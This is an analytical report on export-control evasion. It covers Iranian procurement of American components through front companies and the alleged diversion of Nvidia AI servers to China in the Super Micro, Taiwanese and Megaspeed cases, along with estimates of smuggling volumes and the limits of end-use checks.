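In September 2014 Ardakani ordered ten high-power transistors at $1,500 each. The manufacturer sells them for uses such as marine radar. Lam and others had a Canadian company buy them from an American distributor, and the packing list recorded the customer's assurance that the transistors would not leave the country of delivery. Four days after placing the order, the Canadian company sent them to Hong Kong. Lam then gave them to an international courier for delivery to Tehran, declaring them as $136.80 worth of "integrated circuits", less than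 1% of what Ardakani had paid. Lam also signed the courier's form stating that the goods needed no licence, although it carried a warning that the courier did not take American goods to Iran.

Ardakani's customer then worried that the transistors might be second-hand, so Ardakani, using the name Steve Palmer, asked the manufacturer about a "used" one. A representative replied that there was no second-hand market for such devices and that their export was restricted. The inquiry was odd enough to justify asking where the transistor had come from, but it is unclear from the indictment whether anyone did.

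In the summer of 2015 the distributor did refuse an order. Ardakani wanted analogue-to-digital converter boards, which have uses in radar and communications, and Lam tried to buy them for delivery to China, but the distributor noticed that they were controlled. Eleven days after Lam reported the refusal, a French company ordered two boards from the same distributor and received them. The boards left for Hong Kong within three days, and Lam sent them to Iran in September. In the Karni case the buyer had gone to another seller after being refused, whereas here the order went to the same seller with only the buyer's name and country changed.

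The emails also give a rare indication of what refusals cost the Iranian side. Lam quoted a higher price for goods that had to come by another route than for goods that the distributor would send to China.

| Part | Price if the distributor ships to China | Price by another route | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microwave amplifier | $725 | $980 | 35% |
| Transistor test board | $620 | $1,150 | 85% |
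| Converter board | $495 | $870 | 76% |

Only the increase for the converter boards followed an actual refusal. The other two were Lam's predictions, and a middleman has an incentive to exaggerate the difficulty. The distributor charged the French company about $417 a board, so the extra money went to the intermediaries. Ardakani accepted the higher price at once. His customer had already told him they expected to pay more for controlled parts.

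Still, the controls sometimes hindered purchases. In April 2015 Lam's supplier mistakenly ordered evaluation boards instead of three amplifiers. When Ardakani asked for the right parts, one American company would not ship them to China and the distributor had run out. The indictment records no later delivery. Prosecutors unsealed it in December 2023, eight years after the last shipment it describes.

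### How quickly new fronts appeared

According to Forbes (2013), listing companies had so little effect partly because the United States often listed a company but not the people who ran it, so they closed it and opened another. This is especially easy in Hong Kong, where firms known as company secretaries will register a company, file its annual returns and provide an address.

The Wisconsin Project follows a network led by Emily Liu, a Chinese national accused of buying American parts since 2007 for Iranian makers of radars, missile guidance and drone components. The Treasury Department sanctioned Liu and three of her companies in July 2017, and two of the companies later dissolved. Innovia, another supplier in the network, started in 2017 with the same company secretary and was not sanctioned until October 2025. Liu's brother-in-law founded another company in 2024.

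BIS responded by listing addresses as well as companies. More than 1,400 entities used the first 16 addresses in Hong Kong and Turkey that it listed in 2024, so listing an address covers far more potential fronts than listing a company. But the company secretaries can move. One moved to another building about a month after BIS listed its office. Another had moved out nine months before BIS listed its old address, though it resigned from two clients soon after the Treasury sanctioned them.

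Address listings can still flag buyers that a list of names would miss. Kharon found that two front companies sanctioned for supplying a drone-parts buyer had been using addresses already on the BIS list. A seller who searched for those addresses would have had a reason to stop, even before the companies' names were listed.

Changing a company's owner is another way to keep it operating. According to Kharon, an Iranian businessman transferred one of his Turkish trading companies to someone else two weeks after the Treasury sanctioned him over missile supplies in November 2025.

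Dubai is still part of the trade. In May 2026 the Treasury Department sanctioned a network that had used two Dubai companies to forward American equipment to Iran. Iran Watch's *Sanctioning Iranian-Affiliated Fraud Network Targeting American Companies* explains that the network's members built websites imitating real American businesses and ordered in their names. This has the same advantage as using another customer's licence, because a seller who looks up the company finds a real business with a real history. The seller would have to contact that business independently to discover that it had ordered nothing.

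### A legal way to buy

The 2015 nuclear deal (JCPOA) gave Iran a lawful alternative for buying nuclear-related goods. A government whose exporter wanted to sell to Iran could submit a proposal, and a Procurement Working Group of the deal's participants would review it and recommend approval or rejection. The JCPOA Joint Commission's *Decision of the Joint Commission* (2016) set out the procedures and provided an optional application form and an optional end-use certificate.

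Some sellers used the approval process. A report to the UN Security Council (2018) records 13 proposals from three states. The working group had recommended eight for approval, the states had withdrawn two, and three were still under review. The United States left the nuclear deal in May 2018 and brought back its sanctions, so even an approved sale could endanger a company's American business. By the time of a report to the UN Security Council (2025), the working group had met 99 times and had no proposals to consider.

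The channel was never likely to replace the smuggling networks. It covered nuclear-related goods, so it could not help a buyer of drone electronics. It could help an Iranian company that was willing to document a civilian project, but it was of little use to a buyer like Jamili, who had described the work he was buying for in 2007 as "secret".

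## How do restricted AI chips reach China through third countries?

The Iranian buyers' parts were often small enough to send by courier, but a Chinese laboratory that wants to train large AI models needs hundreds of servers, which are heavy, expensive and available from only a few suppliers. An order of that size attracts attention inside the supplier. In the two cases with the most detailed allegations, prosecutors accuse the suppliers' own sales staff of helping the smugglers get past company checks, much as employees of MKS's Shanghai subsidiary did with the gauges.

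### The sales channel

Nvidia, the Californian company that designs the chips in these cases, sells them to server builders such as Super Micro Computer, also of California. The builder sells the servers either directly to the customer or through distributors and resellers, and the customer may rent space for them in another company's data centre. Each firm deals mainly with the next one in the chain, so Nvidia may know a final customer only from documents that several other companies have passed along.

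For its newest products, Nvidia tries to identify the end user as well as the buyer. Taiwanese prosecutors described the rules when they charged a group of managers in August 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026). Buyers of Super Micro servers with Nvidia's B300 chips must be on an Nvidia whitelist, must document the end user and end use for Nvidia and Super Micro to verify, and may not resell the servers. For orders of more than eight servers, staff from both companies must also inspect the site.

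According to the prosecutors, the Taiwanese server seller Flying Tiger Technology got onto the whitelist by undisclosed means and ordered 130 servers, which it said would be located in a data centre run by Chief Telecom. The defendants allegedly knew that the site had too little electricity and bandwidth for the servers. A distribution manager in Nvidia's Taiwan office nevertheless asked Nvidia to approve the order and said that the required verification was complete, and Super Micro agreed to the sale.

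Flying Tiger's first buyer ran out of money after buying two servers. The head of Albatron Technology, one of Super Micro's distributors, allegedly found a Chinese buyer to replace it, and a sales manager at Super Micro's Taiwan branch helped bring in another. In all, 74 servers reached Chinese buyers, 50 of them through Indonesia and eight through Japan and Hong Kong. The Taiwanese authorities seized the other 56.

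If the allegations are true, the rule meant to stop the sale was sound, because an honest site visit would have revealed the power shortage. Nvidia would have missed the shortage because it relied on its own local manager to report what the visit found. The charges are breach of trust and forgery, and no court has yet ruled on them.

### The Super Micro case

American prosecutors make similar accusations about a much larger trade. In March 2026 they charged three people: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded Super Micro, sat on its board and ran business development; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom they call a "fixer". The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarises the indictment. The alleged scheme worked like this:

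1. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives at a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use.
2. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, from where they went to Company-1.
3. Company-1 had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China.

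Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The Justice Department says that at least $510 million worth of American-assembled servers, equal to about a fifth of those purchases, went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. It gives no diversion figure for any other period, though news reports often treat the full $2.5 billion as diverted. A rush to beat the AI Diffusion Rule, which was due to take effect in mid-May, would explain the timing, but the department's summary does not give a reason.

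In a separate Los Angeles case, prosecutors acknowledged that shipments to Malaysia and Singapore had needed no licence at the time, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). If Company-1 was in a country like those, no licensing officer would have reviewed its orders, and the conspirators mainly had to convince Super Micro's compliance team.

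That team became suspicious as Company-1's purchases grew, so it put shipments on hold and began audits. According to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which draws on the indictment, Liaw and Chang allegedly took steps to get the holds lifted. Chang allegedly worked with Company-1's executives to manage the auditors' access, arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and helped produce false leases to make it look as though Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

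The real servers had gone, so the defendants also allegedly filled Company-1's warehouses with thousands of non-working copies of Super Micro's machines to show the auditors. The compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at an audit in August 2025.

Some of the same dummies were used again when the US Commerce Department came to verify the purchases on 19 December. The day before, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers and moving them onto the dummies and their boxes. Sun then allegedly posed as an assistant from the buyer's law firm and answered the inspecting officer's questions. The Justice Department calls this an attempt to pass the inspection but does not say whether it fooled the officer.

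Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts covering conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States, as well as obstruction of justice (Reuters, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, via AsiaOne, 2026). His plea agreement requires him to provide information and testify if prosecutors ask. He is due to be sentenced on 8 September 2027.

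The plea is strong evidence of a conspiracy, but it does not establish how much equipment the group diverted or that anyone else is guilty. Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). Chang is in Taiwan and has not appeared in court.

The court first set Liaw's trial for 2 November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty to smuggling*. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that the trial was postponed to March 2027 after Liaw's lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to the defence. On 1 December, EconoTimes wrote that Liaw was due in court on 3 May 2027 but did not say whether that was for the trial.

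Super Micro is not a defendant. On the day of the arrests, it announced that it had put the two employees on leave and dropped Sun as a contractor (Supermicro, 2026). Its chief executive, Charles Liang, later argued that the three men had deceived the company too, and its independent directors opened an investigation. In August the company said that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). That statement does not cover Liaw, who had left the board. The holds and audits support the company's account to some extent, because a wholly complicit firm would not have needed dummy servers. But they also mean that people inside Super Micro had doubts about Company-1 while the sales continued.

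On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao. CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* (2026) describes Shao as the head of an unnamed Chinese electronics company. The new indictment alleges that Shao, Liaw and Chang diverted servers for customers including Megaspeed, according to the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Investigators already knew Megaspeed well by then.

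### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International is a Singapore company that rents out computing power from data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. It split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023 and set up a Malaysian subsidiary that soon bought nearly $2 billion of Nvidia's most advanced products, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. By 2025 its imports had reached $4.6 billion, and it had become Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia.

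Reporters who visited the company's Singapore office on a weekday found only two employees. According to a letter from Senator Cotton's office, most of the company's executives were based in China, its chips had come through a subsidiary of the US-sanctioned Chinese company Inspur, and American officials had found controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre. The company stopped ordering from Nvidia in the summer of 2025, when Malaysia and Singapore began to act against chip smuggling. World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reports that Aaron Bartnick, who worked on technology security in the Biden administration, saw "many red flags" in the company.

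The most suggestive evidence is that Megaspeed imported more chips than its known data centres seemed able to hold, which first attracted the attention of US officials (Tom's Hardware). Such a gap is a good reason to investigate, but it can have innocent explanations. Chips can wait in storage until a building is finished, as the boxed ones may have been doing, and a company may have undisclosed sites. To distinguish these cases from smuggling, an investigator would have to find the missing chips.

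US investigators have also been asking whether Singapore-registered Megaspeed is really a Chinese company, according to Crypto News Navigator's summary of reporting by Bloomberg. If so, it may have broken export controls even if every chip stayed in Malaysia, because the controls also restrict supplies to Chinese companies' operations abroad. Customers in China could also have used the chips in Malaysia over the internet.

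Nvidia repeatedly said that it had found no evidence of diversion by Megaspeed (Thairath Online). That may be true, but it is much less reassuring because Nvidia has also said that it cannot see what happens to hardware after it leaves authorised channels. Alice Huang, the Megaspeed executive at the centre of the New York Times investigation, did not respond to the newspaper's questions. The Commerce Department would not confirm or deny that it was investigating, while Singapore's police confirmed that they were looking into possible breaches of local law.

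The December charges make the case against Megaspeed much more serious. *Jensen Huang Faces Two New Bombshells as Nvidia Scrutiny Grows* (Gooding, 2026) reports that Jamie McDonald, the US Attorney in Manhattan, said the customers behind the scheme included some "with ties to the Chinese military". However, Megaspeed is not one of the three defendants, and the allegation that others diverted Super Micro servers on its behalf does not account for the chips it imported in its own name, most of which reportedly came from the Inspur subsidiary.

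The March charges do not contain enough information to identify Company-1 as Megaspeed or any other firm. They give its location only as Southeast Asia, which could mean Singapore, Bangkok or Kuala Lumpur.

### Smaller consignments

Much of the trade that leaves public traces is far smaller in scale. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers, and found three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach users in China.

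| Pathway | What C4ADS found | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes, July 2025 to January 2026 | At least 56 chips worth $1.7 million | About $30,000 a chip |
| Shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China, 2023 to 2025 | 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million | About $268,000 a shipment |
| Companies with hidden owners | Megaspeed, whose ultimate owners may have links to China | – |

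The universities bought their chips from companies without recognised credentials, as part of larger contracts worth millions of dollars. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. These purchases were the last stage of the chips' journey, so they show who wanted the chips but not how the sellers got them into China.

The shipments are better evidence of transit through third countries. At the universities' prices, the average shipment would contain about nine chips, or roughly one server. This comparison is rough because the two sets of records may cover different models. The November 2026 licensing rule covers Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but not India.

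C4ADS says its findings "almost certainly understate" the trade. It searched about six months of Chinese procurement records and counted only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned, so it would have missed any that were described as something else. The 50 shipments it found are worth less than 3% as much as the servers that prosecutors say went to China in those few weeks of spring 2025. Trade data would probably have missed those servers too, because they travelled in unmarked boxes. The C4ADS figures therefore help identify routes but are a poor basis for estimating how much moves along them.

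Court cases reveal some of the other methods. Prosecutors in Tampa say the nominal buyer was Janford Realtor, a company that had never completed a property deal. Prosecutors in Houston say people at a warehouse removed Nvidia's markings and relabelled the goods "SANDKYAN", a brand that does not exist. The Justice Department reports that one man and his company pleaded guilty in the Houston investigation, and that Alan Hao Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Other smugglers have waited until after an inspection to take the chips out of the servers.

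### When would smuggling stop paying?

People take these risks because the profits can be very large. In the Taiwanese case, one fugitive allegedly received more than $21.2 million from reselling 74 servers, or about $286,000 per server. Prosecutors call this "illicit proceeds", which could mean profit or revenue. Profit seems more likely, because $286,000 would be a surprisingly low price for a server with Nvidia's newest chips.

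Suppose a trader buys servers for $50 million and resells them in China for $103 million. The markup is 106%, compared with the 35% to 85% that Gary Lam quoted his Iranian customer for taking a less direct route. If the deal succeeds, the trader makes $53 million. If the authorities catch it, assume that the trader loses the servers, which cost $50 million, and pays a fine of F million dollars. With p as the chance of being caught, the expected profit in millions of dollars is:

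(1 − p) × 53 − p × (50 + F)

This falls to zero when p = 53 ÷ (103 + F). Above that chance, the average deal loses money.

| What the trader loses if caught | Chance of being caught at which the trade stops paying |
|---|---|
| The profit only | 100% |
| The servers, with no fine | 51% |
| The servers and a $50 million fine | 35% |
| The servers and a $100 million fine | 26% |
| The servers and a $206 million fine, twice the resale price | 17% |

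In the first row, the authorities discover the deal after the sale and take only the $53 million gain. This leaves the trader no worse off than without the deal, so it is worth trying unless discovery is certain. Seizing the goods costs the trader more, but the authorities would have to seize over half of consignments to make the trade unprofitable. The Taiwanese authorities seized 43% of Flying Tiger's servers. A trader who lost that share of a $50 million order would sell the rest for about $59 million at these prices and still come out $9 million ahead.

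The calculation leaves out the trader's expenses, which lower the chance of seizure needed to make the trade unprofitable. If brokers, freight and repacking take half the margin, and the trader pays for them even if the deal fails, every figure below the first row halves. The trade would then become unprofitable at a 26% chance of seizure alone, or a 13% chance of seizure with a $100 million fine. Anything that forces smugglers to hire more intermediaries therefore has some value even if the goods still get through.

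The real chance of being caught is unknown because nobody knows how many chips have escaped notice. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a range equivalent to 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025. If the chance were 10% and expenses were zero, the fine would have to reach $427 million to cancel out the expected profit on a $50 million purchase, or $957 million if the chance were 5%. A front company with a rented office cannot pay fines that large, and its owners can abandon it.

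A prison sentence is harder to absorb than a financial loss. The main charge in the Super Micro case carries up to 20 years. Suppose a sales manager would get $1 million for pushing an order through, and regards losing a career and several years of freedom as equivalent to losing $10 million. If being caught also means giving up the $1 million, the manager should refuse once the chance of being caught exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%, far below the figures for the trader in the table. The numbers are invented, but salaried staff at a well-known company have more to lose than a shell company does and are easier to find.

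This deterrent is weaker for people who can stay out of prosecutors' reach. Chang has remained in Taiwan since the charges, and the person in charge of Flying Tiger is missing. Customers in China risk little beyond their deposits. Prosecutors probably have the most influence over employees of chip designers, server builders and distributors, whose help the largest alleged schemes needed to get their orders approved.

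## How many chips get through?

Researchers estimate how many chips are smuggled by starting from known cases and working out how many chips those cases miss. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, made the most detailed estimate in April 2026. It estimated that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, and it is 90% confident that the number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, and a newer B200 counts as about 2.5. The estimate leaves out chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries.

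### Counting at both ends

Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and reach a buyer in China, so Epoch estimates the number of smuggled chips twice, once at each of these points.

Epoch's diversion estimate begins with a list of alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, taken from indictments and press investigations. The list omits attempts known to have failed. The cases add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch reduces this total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then scales it up to account for unreported smuggling.

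The resale estimate starts with the number of vendors in China, where selling these chips is legal, so vendors advertise and reporters can find them. In the summer of 2024, the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors and the New York Times nearly 100. Epoch multiplies the number of vendors (38 to 150 in 2024, 20 to 200 in 2025) by the number of chips each sells in a year, generally between about 200 and 12,000. It then adds chips that users import without a vendor, assuming that vendors handle about 82% of the trade. For example, if 75 vendors each sold 1,500 chips a year, they would sell 112,500 in all, and the total including direct imports would be about 137,000.

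Because every input is uncertain, Epoch uses a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each input from its range, works out the total, and repeats this many times. The median is the middle result.

| Estimate | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

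Epoch gives more weight to the diversion estimate, which has more cases with specific quantities, yet the combined median is closer to the resale estimate. Both simulations occasionally produce very high totals, so averaging a result from each raises the median. Averaging also narrows the range, which would be fully justified only if the errors in the two estimates were independent, but several of the same brokers' deals appear in the evidence for both.

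### The detection rate

A simplified version of the diversion estimate needs only three numbers. Take the 282,000 alleged H100-equivalents, assume that 80% of what the allegations describe is accurate, and assume that 25% of all smuggling has come to light:

282,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 = 902,400

This is far above Epoch's median of 530,000, mainly because Epoch discounts the two largest cases individually. Super Micro (141,000) and Megaspeed (111,000) make up 89% of the alleged total. The Super Micro indictment alleges that "most" of the servers went to China, so Epoch assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth did. For Megaspeed, it assumes that between none and all of 50,000 missing chips went there. Using the midpoints of those two ranges cuts the starting figure from 282,000 to about 191,000, and the result to 612,000.

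| Share of smuggling that has come to light | Total with all cases at face value | Total with the two largest cases discounted |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.26 million | 1.53 million |
| 25% | 902,000 | 612,000 |
| 60% | 376,000 | 255,000 |
| 80% | 282,000 | 191,000 |

The estimate of how many chips get through varies eightfold with the detection rate, which is the input with the least evidence behind it. Epoch's report gives inconsistent 90% ranges for this rate, 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a note. The medians are almost the same (25% and 24.5%), so the discrepancy mostly affects the low end of the chip estimate.

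Epoch bases its median partly on estimates that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. It considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender can expose earlier deals. That is reasonable, but chip smuggling has a short history and a few very large operators. A 25% rate implies that hidden schemes have moved three times as many chips as the known ones, including the one involving Super Micro. Very large schemes may be harder to hide than small ones, so the share of smuggled chips that authorities detect may be higher than 25%.

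The method also depends heavily on which cases become public. If prosecutors had never charged the Super Micro defendants, the simple calculation would have given 451,000 instead of 902,000, even though the number of chips in China would have been the same.

Evidence published since April could move the estimate either way. Nvidia's audit of Megaspeed in late 2025 found about 86,000 of at least 136,000 imported chips, leaving the 50,000 counted as missing. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, notes that Nvidia later claimed to have identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses. If that is right, the second-largest case shrinks to almost nothing. But he also cites a report in The Information that a former Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China, which would be more than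 all the cases on Epoch's list combined. The report relies on two people who know the executive, and Megaspeed may have bought some of those chips.

### Estimates with shared sources

Two other estimates look like independent support for Epoch's. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published an estimate for 2024 in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). It simulated smuggling through shell companies that buy small batches from resellers, and through cloud providers that buy in bulk as fronts and send on part of the order. Its median estimate was 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, added an estimate for 2025.

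| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled in 2024 | 140,000 chips | Uses the CNAS figure | 169,000 chips |
| Smuggled in 2025 | Not covered | 312,000 H100-equivalents | 480,000 H100-equivalents |
| Total for both years | Not covered | 452,000 H100-equivalents | About 660,000 H100-equivalents |
| Main evidence | Press reports from 2024 | CNAS, the Super Micro case, a Financial Times report | CNAS's vendor figures, the Super Micro case, the same Financial Times report |

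The estimates' agreement only weakly confirms them because they share so much evidence. ChinaTalk copied CNAS's median for 2024, and Epoch modelled its resale estimate on CNAS's work. If CNAS overestimated how much a typical vendor sells, both later totals are probably too high. The Super Micro charges alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. ChinaTalk also counts each of CNAS's 140,000 chips as one H100, although Epoch calculates that CNAS's mix of older and newer chips was equivalent to only about 103,000 H100s.

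As a separate check, CNAS researchers found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The stock that sellers advertised implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. The researchers called this data "patchy and likely unreliable", and sellers can easily advertise chips they do not have.

Repetition can make the evidence look even stronger. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites "one estimate" of over 450,000 smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025, which is close to both ChinaTalk's 452,000 H100-equivalents and Epoch's separate count of 466,000 chips. A reader who saw all three could easily mistake them for three separate findings.

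### The gap in Malaysia's trade figures

Customs records offer a check that does not depend on brokers or indictments. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz also wrote Epoch's April report, but this analysis uses new data.

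Smuggling would explain why the two countries' figures differ. Exporters in Malaysia have a much stronger reason to disguise controlled servers than importers in China, where trading in the chips is legal. In October 2026 Malaysian authorities intercepted $12.2 million worth of servers that had been declared as electric components before re-export, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). If that shipment had got through, Malaysia's export records would have listed it as electric components rather than servers.

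The gap between China's and Malaysia's figures could also have innocent explanations. Importing countries often record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they are going next. A server assembled in Malaysia and sold through Singapore could therefore appear in China's figures as Malaysian and in Malaysia's as an export to Singapore. Malaysia's export figures may also omit goods that pass through free-trade zones. Import values usually include freight and insurance, but those costs could not explain a sixfold difference. The category also includes ordinary servers that need no licence.

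If the whole $3.2 billion gap was smuggled AI servers, it would represent about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the price per unit of computing power that Epoch uses for the Super Micro case. If importers declared black-market prices twice as high, it would represent about 90,000. Both figures are plausible for one country's share of Epoch's total, but they are too uncertain to narrow Epoch's range for that total.

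The gap is also small beside Malaysia's own purchases. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) puts Malaysia's imports of graphics processors, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI, at $4.9 billion in 2024 and $6.45 billion in the first four months of 2025. Some of the increase may have been for local data centres, and Tom's Hardware notes that buyers were also hurrying to buy ahead of the AI Diffusion Rule. Import growth alone is therefore poor evidence of smuggling.

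### Nvidia's position and the missing figures for 2026

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that he saw no evidence of diversion to China. In October 2026 a security firm found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips on the network of state-owned China Telecom. Nvidia then called smuggling "a drop in the bucket" (Tom's Hardware, *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*). Six weeks later Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

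The written testimony *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) maintains that Nvidia has not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China. It adds that the company has new tracking software and a chief compliance officer, but that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

The "drop in the bucket" description is fair for Nvidia's worldwide business but misleading for China. Epoch estimates that the smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world's AI computing power but a third of China's.

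Huang did not tell the senators how many chips had got through. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Chip Smuggling Suspicions Spur Call for Tighter US Export Controls* (2026) summarises a Council on Foreign Relations analysis from that week that concluded the scale "remains unknown". The estimates by CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch all stop at the end of 2025 or earlier. Epoch thinks the break-up of several large operations may have reduced the flow since then, but it has not estimated the number for 2026.

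### Do the leaks defeat the controls?

The case that the controls failed is fairly strong. Epoch's median estimate is comparable to the computing power that xAI, a leading American AI company, had at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk finds that China obtained about as much foreign computing power through smuggling as through legal purchases. At the top of Epoch's range, most of China's AI computing power would be smuggled.

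These comparisons leave out how much Chinese companies would have bought if they had been free to. The table below gives rough estimates that include it. ChinaTalk cites a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents and puts China's legal purchases of foreign chips at about 460,000. The shares in the first column are assumptions.

| Share of the world's chips China would have bought | Amount (H100-equivalents) | Shortfall after legal purchases | How much of the shortfall 660,000 smuggled would fill |
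|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 million | 540,000 | All of it |
| 10% | 2 million | 1.54 million | 43% |
| 20% | 4 million | 3.54 million | 19% |

The 5% row seems too low for a country with the world's second-largest AI industry. In either of the other rows, the controls kept out more computing power than smugglers brought in. But if smugglers actually brought in 1.6 million, they would have filled the whole gap in the 10% row as well.

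China's share of the world's AI computing power also suggests that the controls have had an effect. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 10% of the computing power added since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72% in the United States. These figures come partly from customs records, which may miss smuggled chips, but adding all 660,000 would raise China's share by only about three percentage points. Domestic production has not made up the difference, and Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

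By 2026 both Washington and Beijing were limiting the flow of chips into China. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the January licensing rule could permit up to one million chip exports to China, more than Epoch's median estimate of the number smuggled over two years. Yet Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 of Nvidia's H200s had entered mainland China by November. Crawford's *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's approval. If Beijing is turning away legal chips, it might also have limited purchases in earlier years, which would make the lower rows of the table less likely.

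Chinese buyers also pay more for smuggled chips. Epoch suggests that resale prices may be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's, so a fixed budget buys half to two-thirds as many chips. The premium varies widely, however. One broker's $180 million order sold for $230 million, only 28% more. ChinaTalk adds that Nvidia would not service large clusters of smuggled chips, and that it is unclear how well other engineers could repair them.

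Rental prices are some evidence against a lasting shortage. CNAS cites a September 2024 Financial Times article whose headline said that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. Rental prices also depend on local demand and electricity costs, but if the controls had made chips very scarce, rents in China should have been higher.

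## How well do end-use checks detect diversion?

End-use checks are the US government's main way of looking for chip smuggling once goods are abroad, and any estimate of smuggling depends on how much of it is detected. Nobody knows what share of diversions the checks catch, because nobody knows how many of the buyers that passed were diverting goods. The public record does show how many checks officials conduct, how some of them turned out, and how officials responded to the bad results.

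### Visits and results

The Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 were pre-licence checks, and the rest were post-shipment verifications.

Export control officers posted to US embassies and consulates made about 88% of the visits, or roughly 1,620. Axios (2025) reported that BIS had 12 of these officers in June 2025. If that was typical of the year, each officer averaged about 135 visits, more than one every two working days. They also have to travel, write up their findings and deal with local governments and companies.

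BIS now has more officers overseas and wants many more. Its head told a House committee in July that the bureau had 25 enforcement officials overseas and was asking for 65 in 2027 (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). At the 2025 rate of visits per officer, 65 officers could make almost 8,800 visits a year. The request would raise the enforcement unit's budget from $122 million to $301 million, but most of the new staff would work in the United States. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg counts 290 extra enforcement agents at home and 40 extra officers abroad.

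BIS's enforcement chief, Peters (2026), told Congress in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* that the misuse of American technology had grown beyond the bureau's resources. But BIS's funding had already roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in June 2025 that the bureau had no long-term plan for working out how many staff it needs.

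BIS checks a tiny share of total trade. In fiscal 2024 it selected 174 of about 1.8 million exports to China and Hong Kong for a post-shipment verification, roughly one in 10,000, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026). The 1.8 million exports include ordinary goods that no one has reason to divert, so BIS presumably checks a higher share of sensitive goods.

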